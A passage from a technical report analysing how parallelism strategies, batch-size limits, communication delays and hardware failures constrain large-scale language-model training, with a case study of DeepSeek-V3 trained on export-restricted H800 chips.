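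It also assumes that all links have the same speed, which overstates the requirement for real clusters. The eight H100s in a server can first add up their gradients over their fast links, so that each sends only an eighth of the total to other servers. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) therefore uses the server's combined network speed of 400 GB per second. In the example, that lowers the smallest batch from 133 million to about 17 million tokens. Most of this reduction disappears if the 64 chips share one copy of the model, because the chips within a server then hold different parameters and have no gradients in common to add.

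### Sharded data parallelism

An H100 has enough memory to train a model with at most 5 billion parameters, so ordinary data parallelism can't train a larger one. Sharded data parallelism (FSDP or ZeRO-3) removes this limit by storing only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser values on each chip.

Just before computing a layer, the chips gather its parameters from one another, and they discard them afterwards. They gather the parameters again for the backward pass. Then they sum the gradients, and each chip receives only the sums for its own slice. Each of these three transfers moves about 2N bytes per chip, so the total is about 6N, compared with 4N for ordinary data parallelism.

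How To Scale Your Model finds that the extra traffic need not add any time, because it occurs in the forward pass, when the links would otherwise be idle. The smallest batch is still F ÷ B, as for ordinary data parallelism under the stricter assumption.

An experiment in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* shows the effect of making the batch per chip too small. The researchers, most of them from Nvidia, trained a model with 175 billion parameters on A100s and kept the global batch at 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. They compared sharded data parallelism with their own combination of methods, which splits each copy of the model over 96 chips. The training times are their estimates for 300 billion tokens.

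| A100s | Tokens per chip | Sharded: trillion FLOP/s per chip | Sharded: training time | Combined: trillion FLOP/s per chip | Combined: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 8,192 | 144 | 90 days | 153 | 84 days |
| 768 | 4,096 | 88 | 74 days | 149 | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 2,048 | 44 | 74 days | 141 | 23 days |

Under sharded data parallelism, going from 768 to 1,536 chips saved no time. Each chip had half as much text to process but still had to receive and send the same parameters and gradients, and this exchange took longer than the arithmetic. Combining the figures with the formulas above gives about 65 seconds per step and about 16 GB per second of traffic per chip, compared with a rated 25 GB per second.

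The comparison somewhat favours Nvidia's method because the researchers ran sharded data parallelism without tensor parallelism, which they acknowledge could improve the result. Still, the combined method lost only 8% of its speed per chip when the cluster grew fourfold, which shows how much a developer can gain by splitting the model as well as the batch.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer among chips. Much of a layer's arithmetic is in two matrix multiplications. The first expands the d numbers that represent each token to w numbers, and the second reduces them to d again. Each of k chips holds some of the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications without exchanging data in between.

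The chips do have to communicate before and after. Each needs the complete input, and each produces only a partial sum of the output. In the forward pass for b tokens, a chip performs 4bdw ÷ k operations and exchanges about 4bd bytes. Adding chips to the group reduces the arithmetic per chip but not the activations that each one exchanges. Dividing one time by the other gives

communication time ÷ arithmetic time = (k × chip speed) ÷ (w × link speed)

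The batch size cancels out, so a larger batch doesn't help. Communication takes no longer than the arithmetic only if the group's combined speed, k × chip speed, is no more than w × link speed.

For Meta's Llama 3 70B, where w is about 30,000, this allows at most 13 H100s running at peak speed and connected by links of 450 GB per second. With eight chips, communication takes about 60% as long as arithmetic. If the links between those eight chips carried only 50 GB per second, communication would take more than five times as long as arithmetic.

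Tensor traffic is also harder to overlap with computation than the exchange of gradients. A chip can send the gradients of one layer while it computes those of the next, but it can't start a multiplication before the input has arrived. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* counts four all-reduces per layer for every piece of the batch, two in each pass. It recommends keeping tensor parallelism within a server and using other methods to divide work between servers. In the paper's tests, a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism cut throughput by up to half, even with fast network links between servers.

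### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each chip or group of chips holds a block of layers, called a stage. When a stage finishes its part of the forward pass, it sends the activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way.

Pipeline parallelism requires little data exchange. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* describes a trillion-parameter model split over 64 pipeline stages of eight chips each. By the paper's formulas, each chip exchanges about 1.5 GB per 2,048-token sequence for tensor parallelism, but only about 0.2 GB to pass the sequence to the next stage and return its gradients. The researchers cut the 0.2 GB to an eighth by having each of the eight chips send a different part of the activations, which the receiving server then reassembled over its fast links.

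The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch moved through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage could work at any moment. The software therefore cuts the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, so that different stages can work on different pieces. The last of p stages still waits while the first piece passes through the p − 1 stages before it. It then has m pieces to process, and the same delay occurs in reverse during the backward pass. The share of time each stage spends idle is

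idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the idle share is 47% for 8 pieces, 18% for 32 and 10% for 64. Keeping the idle share small therefore requires many pieces, so either the batch must be large or the pieces must be small. Very small pieces make each multiplication less efficient, because the chip loads the same weights from memory to process less text.

A schedule called interleaving can reduce the idle time. Each stage holds several separate blocks of layers rather than one, so each piece passes through the pipeline several times. With i blocks per stage, m in the formula becomes i × m, but the traffic between stages grows about i-fold. The Megatron-LM researchers measured a throughput gain of about 10%.

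Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe another schedule that can eliminate the idle time. In the backward pass, earlier stages wait only for the gradients of the activations. A stage can send these on first and calculate the gradients of its own parameters later, when it would otherwise be idle. The schedule needs at least 2p − 1 pieces and about twice as much memory as interleaving.

### Expert parallelism

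Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each expert layer, the chips send every token's activations to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and those chips send the results back. Both steps are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip may send data to every other. SemiAnalysis counts roughly 120 exchanges in one forward pass of Kimi K2.5, a model with 384 experts per layer and about 60 layers. Training also requires exchanges during the backward pass.

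A calculation like the one for tensor parallelism shows when these exchanges take too long. If an expert is a pair of matrices with an inner width of v, then in the forward pass

communication time ÷ arithmetic time = chip speed ÷ (v × link speed)

The ratio doesn't depend on batch size or the number of experts per token, because both change the arithmetic and the traffic in the same proportion. Suppose v is 2,048 and a chip has a useful speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s. Communication then takes less than half as long as the experts' arithmetic at 450 GB/s, and about four times as long at 50 GB/s. A chip with a quarter of the speed and the same 50 GB/s link would spend about as long on communication as on arithmetic, so slower chips have an advantage here. The calculation leaves out attention, which adds arithmetic that can overlap with the traffic, and assumes that every transfer goes to another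 chip.

It also assumes that the experts receive equal numbers of tokens, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do in their model. If some experts receive more, the chips that hold them take longer and the other chips have to wait.

Makers of scale-up domains cite expert parallelism as a main reason to build larger ones. NVIDIA promotes its 72-GPU racks as a way to spread a model's experts over up to 72 chips connected by fast links. SemiAnalysis likewise concludes that models as sparse as Kimi K2.5 do not perform well over the slower network, but its evidence comes from running a finished model for users. In training, each exchange carries far more tokens, and software can overlap it with more arithmetic.

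### Why slower chips need larger scale-up domains

The rule for tensor parallelism limits the combined speed of a group, regardless of how fast each chip is. With 450 GB/s links, the group in the Llama 3 example can have 13 H100s or 54 chips that are a quarter as fast. The larger group needs a scale-up domain with about four times as many chips. If the slower chips' domain is no larger, each tensor group is only a quarter as fast, and the developer needs four times as many groups.

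Those extra groups can run more copies of the model, which leaves less text for each copy, or add stages to the pipeline. Either use increases idle time if the global batch stays the same. The next table shows this for a hypothetical cluster with a global batch of 3,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 26 million tokens in total. Each sequence passes through the pipeline as one piece.

| | Fast chips, domains of 8 | Slow chips, domains of 8 | Slow chips, domains of 32 |
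|---|---|---|---|
| Relative speed per chip | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Number of chips | 6,400 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| Chips per tensor group | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copies of the model | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Sequences per copy | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Pipeline idle share | 18% | 47% | 18% |

With domains of eight, the slow cluster takes about 54% longer per step than the fast one, although both have the same total peak throughput. Domains of 32 remove the difference.

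The developer could also cut the idle share to 18% without a larger domain, either by using four times the batch or by interleaving four blocks of layers per stage, though interleaving would quadruple the traffic between stages. The schedule without idle time would not work for the slow chips in domains of eight, since it needs at least 15 pieces for eight stages and each copy has only 8.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach a similar conclusion from the total traffic in a large cluster. For a fixed model and batch, traffic is lowest when the size of the tensor groups grows with the square root of the number of chips, and the numbers of model copies and pipeline stages each grow with its fourth root. Four times as many chips would mean tensor groups twice as large, about 40% more copies and about 40% more stages. Their formula counts only the volume of data, so it ignores idle time and the difference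 between fast and slow links.

Replacing eight fast chips with 32 slow ones quadruples the total traffic within the domain, because each slow chip exchanges as much data as each fast one did. Each chip also works on a narrower slice of the matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs square matrices at least about 900 numbers wide, because with smaller ones memory bandwidth would limit its speed. Dividing a width of 30,000 among 32 chips leaves each with about 940, close to that minimum. A slower chip with the same memory bandwidth could use narrower slices, because it needs fewer operations per byte to stay busy.

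If the fast links reach every chip, slower chips can work with a smaller global batch. How To Scale Your Model finds that when tensor parallelism is combined with sharded data parallelism, the smallest batch per chip is proportional to the square of the ratio of chip speed to link speed. For the TPU v5p and a layer width of 32,768, that minimum is about 100 tokens per chip, compared with 850 for sharded data parallelism alone. A chip with a quarter of the speed and the same links would need a sixteenth as many tokens. The cluster would need four times as many chips to match the original total speed, so the global batch could fall to a quarter of its size.

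That advantage comes from the links, since four times as many chips with the same links have four times the total link capacity. In recent generations of Nvidia servers, arithmetic speed has instead grown faster than network speed. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, an H100 server has about 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of an A100 server but only twice the network speed. The smallest block of weights that keeps a whole server busy therefore grew from about 16,700 numbers on each side to 26,400. A company that makes slower chips can reduce this minimum by giving them faster links. Huawei's domains of up to 8,192 chips are also far larger than the 32-chip domain in the example.

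### How well do communication and arithmetic overlap?

Communication in the background slows the arithmetic, because the two compete for the chip's memory bandwidth, processing units and power. The calculations so far have ignored this effect. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning*, measured it on four types of Nvidia and AMD chips, with models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Overlap slowed the arithmetic by 18.9% on average and by 40% in the worst case. If the arithmetic slowed by the average amount throughout a run, a utilisation of 40% would fall to about 34%.

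Overlapping computation and communication was still faster than doing them in turn, which took 10.2% longer on average and up to 26.6% longer. How much the overlap slowed the arithmetic depended on the method. The slowdown reached 19.2% in one set of tests on H100s with sharded data parallelism, but stayed at or below 5.4% on A100s with pipeline parallelism, because passing activations to one neighbour puts less load on a chip than gathering and adding data from all the chips. All these tests ran inside single servers. Transfers over slower links between servers would take longer, so overlap could save more time but also slow the arithmetic for longer.

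Overlap also raised peak power by up to 25%, and execution time grew by up to 107% under strict power limits. An operator who lowers the power limit to save electricity may therefore lose more speed in a distributed run than a test of the chip's arithmetic alone would suggest.

Communication takes up much of the training time in some production clusters. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports data from a partner company on five models trained with 384 to 1,664 GPUs, in which communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of each training step. Some of this communication may have run at the same time as arithmetic, so these shares may overstate the time lost. But for the two models where communication reached more than half of the step, even good overlap would leave little room for slower links.

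*Lagom* (2026) examines why overlapping communication with arithmetic saves less time than the simple formula predicts. It models an overlapped stretch of work as taking as long as the slower of the two, but corrects for the fact that settings that speed up communication can also take resources away from the arithmetic. Tuning one without the other can therefore lengthen the step.

*Chopper* (2025) traced the transfers in sharded data parallelism on individual GPUs. The median transfer took longer when the arithmetic took longer, although in theory processing more text per chip should not lengthen transfers, because the parameters and gradients stay the same size. This is possibly because chips that finish early start a transfer and then wait for the others. *Chopper* also found that overlapping communication with calculation efficiently matters most with small batches and short sequences,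 because each calculation is short and a larger part of it coincides with communication. Dividing the same batch among more chips moves training towards these conditions, unless each model copy is also split over more chips.

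## At what point does adding chips stop helping?

An extra chip shortens a training run only if it has useful work to do. This becomes harder to achieve as a cluster grows, because the model learns less per token from larger batches, the chips spend more time exchanging data, and breakdowns become more frequent. Slicing adds chips without adding peak throughput, so it does worse only where a limit depends on the number of chips.

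### Critical batch size

Under data parallelism, the global batch tends to grow with the cluster. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. A larger batch makes this estimate less noisy, so the optimiser can take a larger step. Once little noise is left, enlarging the batch further barely improves the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula:

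improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one training example to another, relative to the size of the gradient itself. For a whole run, the formula leads to a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the amount of data, E, that the model needs to reach a given quality:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

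The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, where E_min is the amount of data training needs with a very small batch and S_min is the number of updates it needs with an extremely large one.

| Batch size, relative to the critical batch size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |

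Suppose a developer training at the critical batch size quadruples both the batch size and the number of chips. If each update takes as long as before, the run is 37.5% shorter but uses 2.5 times as much computation.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale also grew as training improved the model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still uses the theory as a rough guide to where returns start to diminish.

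Later researchers measured the critical batch size directly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict, which is a stricter threshold than the one from 2018. With the amount of data held fixed, a model ten times larger had a critical batch only about 22% larger, according to their fitted law. More data had a much stronger effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their law for data as

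critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

Ten times as much data therefore roughly triples the critical batch. For a run on 15 trillion tokens, like the 405-billion-parameter example, the law gives a critical batch of about 36 million tokens, although this extrapolates far beyond the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker Cerebras, also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of data and does not depend on model size.

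*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the limit changes within a single run. The researchers continued training from saved copies of a partly trained model, using different batch sizes, to find the critical batch, the largest that did not worsen the result after the same number of tokens. In models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it during the run, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with a law in which more data always raises the limit. The two studies define the critical batch differently, so they may not conflict, but the difference matters for very long runs.

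The optimiser also affects how large a batch is useful. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, the standard choice. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared AdamW, a close relative, with a newer optimiser called Muon on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Only Muon's results kept improving as the batch grew. The experiments included final batches of 50 and 75 million tokens, at least three times the size Zhang and colleagues' law gives for 3 trillion tokens, the length of the longer run.

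By these figures, plain data parallelism would not work for the earlier example of a cluster as fast as 25,000 H100s, because it would need a batch of about 133 million tokens. If each copy of the model were split over 64 chips, the cluster could become about 17 times faster before its smallest workable batch reached 36 million tokens.

### Communication and delay

The amount of data each chip sends in an all-reduce hardly changes as the cluster grows, but the exchange can still take longer. In a ring, the data must pass through every chip, and each transfer adds a short delay. With thousands of chips, each transfer carries little data, but the delays add up.

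In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect of adding chips on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. They trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for 60 steps at a time and averaged their measurements over the last 50. Their main test used a 7-billion-parameter model and only sharded data parallelism. Each chip processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, so the batch grew with the cluster.

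As the number of chips rose from 128 to 2,048, throughput per chip fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many chips did only about ten times as much work. Power per chip fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because waiting chips still use almost as much electricity as busy ones. Training per watt fell by about a third.

Much of this loss came from how the work was divided among chips. At 2,048 chips, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%, because each exchange of parameters involved fewer chips. If that gain is relative to the same baseline, it brings throughput per chip back to about 96% of its level at 128 chips.

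When the batch size stayed fixed, adding chips lowered utilisation even though the researchers chose the best combination of methods for each cluster. With 32 sequences per update, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 chips to less than 15% on 256. This batch, about 131,000 tokens, is far smaller than those in large production runs. In a more realistic test with 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, going from 512 to 2,048 chips at a fixed batch size lowered utilisation by more than 30%.

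Fernandez and colleagues also compared chip generations, using the best combination of methods for each. Utilisation was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, whose links are slower relative to their arithmetic. If both figures held in larger clusters, 2.2 A100s would do the work of one H100, rather than the 3.2 expected from peak throughput alone. However, the matching A100 cluster would have more than twice as many chips, so exchanging data among them would take longer and offset some of that advantage.

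Meta has since reported high throughput on a far larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s. In periods without failures, each chip averaged about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The test combined several forms of parallelism and used chips in four buildings. Delays between chips in different buildings were 30 times as long as within a rack, so Meta kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only gradients between buildings.

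No one has built a cluster large enough to measure where even the best combination of methods fails. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore simulated three-month training runs to find the amount of computation at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
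| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, server-speed links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, the same links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The limit for dense models on H100s is more than 500 times the computation in the 405-billion-parameter example. At 40% utilisation, a three-month run at that limit would take about 6 million H100s. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit than the H100, again because its links are faster relative to its arithmetic.

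At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips would no longer shorten the run at all. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive this "latency wall" from steps that must happen one after another. Each of a model's L blocks performs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and needs at least as much time again in the backward pass. If each takes at least t seconds, including communication, one update takes at least 4Lt seconds. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens needs 20N ÷ b updates with a batch of b tokens, so

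shortest training time = 80 × N × L × t ÷ b

With 100 blocks, a batch of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 440 trillion parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty in these limits at one or two orders of magnitude. Their simulation leaves out breakdowns. Its results also depend heavily on batch size, which in the main scenario grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grew with the cube root, as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, the limit for dense models on H100s would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

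The measurements by Zhang and colleagues fall between these two scenarios. If data grows with the square root of compute, as in the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, their law implies that the critical batch size grows as compute to the power of 0.235, compared with 0.167 and 0.33 in the scenarios. A 2025 result from Bergsma and colleagues supports the same dependence on data, and Muon may allow still larger batches. These results suggest that the limit is higher than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

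Hardware has also changed since the analysis, which assumed servers of eight chips. Scale-up domains now connect 72 Nvidia chips or thousands of Huawei chips, which is closer to the simulated case with fast links everywhere. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, its summary of the analysis, Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limits in about three years, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. That estimate used the cautious assumption about batch size.

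### Breakdowns

Ordinary training needs every chip to work, so one fault can stop the whole cluster. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025). That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. With four times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, the run would stop every 46 minutes.

To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's values. Frequent saves take time, while infrequent ones mean that a failure destroys more work. If a save takes s minutes and occurs every t minutes, saving takes up s ÷ t of the time. A failure destroys the work of t ÷ 2 minutes on average, which is t ÷ 2M of the time when failures occur every M minutes. The total is smallest when t is √(2sM), and then

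share of time lost ≈ √(2 × save time ÷ time between failures)

The formula leaves out restarts, which add a further loss of time equal to the restart time divided by the time between failures. The next table includes both losses, using the Llama 3 failure rate and assumed save and restart times.

| Chips | Time between failures | Lost with one-minute saves | Lost with five-second saves | Added by ten-minute restarts |
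|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 65,536 | 46 minutes | 21% | 6% | 22% |

Quadrupling the number of chips doubles the loss from checkpoints but quadruples the loss from restarts, so restarts matter more in very large clusters. A developer can offset the increase in checkpoint loss by saving each checkpoint four times as fast.

Saving is slow partly because checkpoints are large. One for the 405-billion-parameter model would hold about 5.7 terabytes. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that the network to the storage system is also often slower than the training network. *FailBench* (2026) lists several remedies: copying the state into the memory of other machines, writing it to disk in the background while training continues, or saving it just before an expected shutdown.

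With such measures, developers have lost little training time on clusters of up to about 32,000 chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on effective training. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97% for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, while Llama 3 had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Failure rates per chip can therefore fall as operators learn which parts break.

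At 100,000 GPUs, however, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes. Scaled in proportion to the number of chips, the failure rate from its 32,000-GPU job would give one about every 50 minutes, and even the Llama 3 rate would give one every 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. Failures may grow faster than the number of chips, or the newer cluster may have been less reliable.

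Restarts also took longer. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacements for failed GPUs could take up to five minutes if the system returned all the GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requested them again. Keeping spare machines ready removed most of that delay, but a full restart still took about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that would leave 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training.

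To avoid restarting the whole cluster when a GPU fails, Meta divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy group while the others work on the next update. It contributes a gradient of zero to that update and so ends up with the same parameters as the rest.

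Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming that each failure stops the whole cluster for three minutes and leaves it running with 11 groups for seven minutes. They base the calculation on a single short test in which they deliberately shut down one group. In that test, handling the failure took about three minutes and bringing the group back took another 100 seconds. The assumed three-minute stop appears to depend on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tried at full scale. With the measured times, the same calculation gives about 72%.

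Losing and regaining groups changes the batch size from one update to the next. The researchers checked whether this harms the model by training smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removing groups. The final results were indistinguishable from normal training, though a test at this scale can't fully establish that the same holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

Some faults do not stop the run. A network link may become slow instead of failing, and all the other chips wait for it. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A chip can also produce wrong numbers without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta traced six Llama 3 interruptions to these silent errors and that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent errors and other numerical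 faults caused 37 interruptions. All came from seven machines, but finding the cause took several hours to several days.

### Which limits penalise slower chips?

Critical batch size depends on the data and the optimiser, and the smallest workable batch depends on total throughput and link speed. Fast and slow chips with equal links therefore reach the limit at the same total throughput, unless the slow chips' scale-up domains are too small.

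The latency wall does not depend directly on the number or speed of chips, although delays tend to grow when more chips take part in each exchange. The earlier fall in utilisation depends on how fast a chip's links and memory are compared with its arithmetic. As an illustration, the next table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula for the largest efficient run to chips four times slower than the original ones.

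| Memory bandwidth and network links per chip | Chips per scale-up domain | Largest efficient run, compared with fast chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 256 times larger |
| Four times slower | Unchanged | 16 times smaller |
| Four times slower | Four times as many | The same |

Delays would begin before the run became 256 times larger, so that figure shows only the direction of the effect. Even when the unfavourable case is applied to the H100's limit, runs of about 10²⁷ FLOP remain possible, about 35 times the compute of the 405-billion-parameter example.

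The most direct drawback of replacing each fast chip with several slower ones is more breakdowns, since there are more processors, boards and cables that can fail. Breakdowns need not rise in proportion to the number of chips, however. Faulty high-bandwidth memory caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and four slow chips may contain no more memory in total than one fast chip. Software bugs caused another 7%, and these need not increase with the number of chips.

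The last table uses the Llama 3 failure rate and five-second saves, and assumes the worst case, in which a slow chip fails as often as a fast one. The final column shows how many slow chips are needed beyond four per fast chip. The figures are approximate and exclude failures among the additional chips.

| Clusters compared | Stop after each failure | Time lost, fast chips | Time lost, slow chips | Additional slow chips |
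|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 fast, 16,000 slow | 10 minutes | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| 25,000 fast, 100,000 slow | 10 minutes | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| 25,000 fast, 100,000 slow | 3 minutes | 6% | 17% | 13% |

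## What have developers achieved with slower or more weakly linked chips?

Export controls have produced two natural experiments in training AI models on weaker hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips in the same server. Huawei trained its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips, which are much slower than Nvidia's best. Neither company has published a run of the same model on H100s, so any estimate of the weaker hardware's disadvantage has to rely on indirect comparisons.

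### DeepSeek-V3: fast chips with weaker links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, eight to a server. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with US export rules.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper from DeepSeek, that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed within a server from 900 to 400 GB per second, counting both directions. The network between servers kept its normal speed, because each H800 had its own 400-gigabit adapter.

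| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | about 989 |
| Link inside the server, each way | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s (about 160 in practice) |
| Link between servers, each way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s (about 40 in practice) |
| Ratio of the two rated link speeds | 9 | 4 |

The H800's slower links affect tensor parallelism most. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, a tensor group could have at most 13 H100s, but only six H800s. In a full server of eight H800s, communication would take about 1.3 times as long as arithmetic, compared with 0.6 times for H100s.

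DeepSeek therefore trained V3 without tensor parallelism. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. This moved much of the traffic onto the network between servers, which the export rules had not slowed. That network is still much slower than NVLink, and exchanging tokens between experts took about as long as the arithmetic. If the chips had not done both at once, this part of the work would have taken about twice as long.

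Giving up tensor parallelism also meant each chip had to store more. To save memory, DeepSeek recomputed some intermediate results during the backward pass and kept the optimiser's running averages as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

DeepSeek dealt with the slow exchange by using a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one small piece of the batch with the backward pass of another. While the chip waits for one piece's tokens to reach their experts, it does the arithmetic for the other piece, and then the two swap roles. To keep pairs available, DualPipe feeds pieces into the pipeline from both ends, so each chip stores two parts of the model instead of one. Zhao and colleagues found that the pipeline was idle for about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or roughly 10% of the time.

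Communication also used some of the chip's processing capacity. The *Technical Report* describes reserving 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks for sending, receiving and forwarding data, so those blocks could not work on the model at the same time. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chip makers add separate hardware for this job.

DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce traffic. Each expert layer has 256 experts divided among eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. If those experts were all on different servers, the token would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek restricted the choice so that a token's experts are on at most four servers. The sending chip transmits the token once to each of those servers, and the chip that receives it passes it on over NVLink.

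The weakened NVLink was fast enough for this exchange. It carries 160 GB per second, 3.2 times the 50 GB per second between servers, so a token can go to an average of 3.2 experts on each server before NVLink becomes the slower step. V3 needs an average of only two per server when a token uses four servers. Once DeepSeek had given up tensor parallelism, an H100's faster NVLink would have done little to speed up this exchange.

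The third technique, 8-bit arithmetic, reduced both computation and traffic. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Sending tokens to the experts in 8-bit form halves the data sent, though the experts' results still travel back as 16-bit numbers. But when the H800 adds up 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running sum, and this loss of precision caused errors of up to almost 2% in DeepSeek's test with large matrices.

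DeepSeek fixed this by moving each partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that one very large value would not reduce the precision of all the others. In test runs of about a trillion tokens, the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

### How much did the weaker links cost DeepSeek?

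Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 43.7% counting the whole attention calculation, or 38.9% leaving out the half that a language model doesn't need because a token cannot depend on later ones. These figures look similar to the 41% that Fernandez and colleagues measured on H100s and the 45% that Meta reported for its 98,000-chip cluster.

The similarity is partly misleading. DeepSeek calculated utilisation by dividing its throughput by the chip's 16-bit peak, although it did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 20%. Some of the shortfall comes from the parts of the model that stayed in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and from the extra steps that protect precision, both of which would also have slowed an H100. The published figures therefore don't show how much the weaker links slowed training, but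 the slowdown was small enough for DeepSeek to reach a normal training speed per chip.

The size of the run made this easier. At the reported speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, each 19.9-second step processed about 63 million tokens, or 31,000 per chip, which gave each chip plenty of arithmetic to do while data moved between chips. Zhang and colleagues' law puts the critical batch size for training on 15 trillion tokens at 36 million tokens. The batch was already larger than that, so a much larger cluster could not simply have used a proportionally larger batch.

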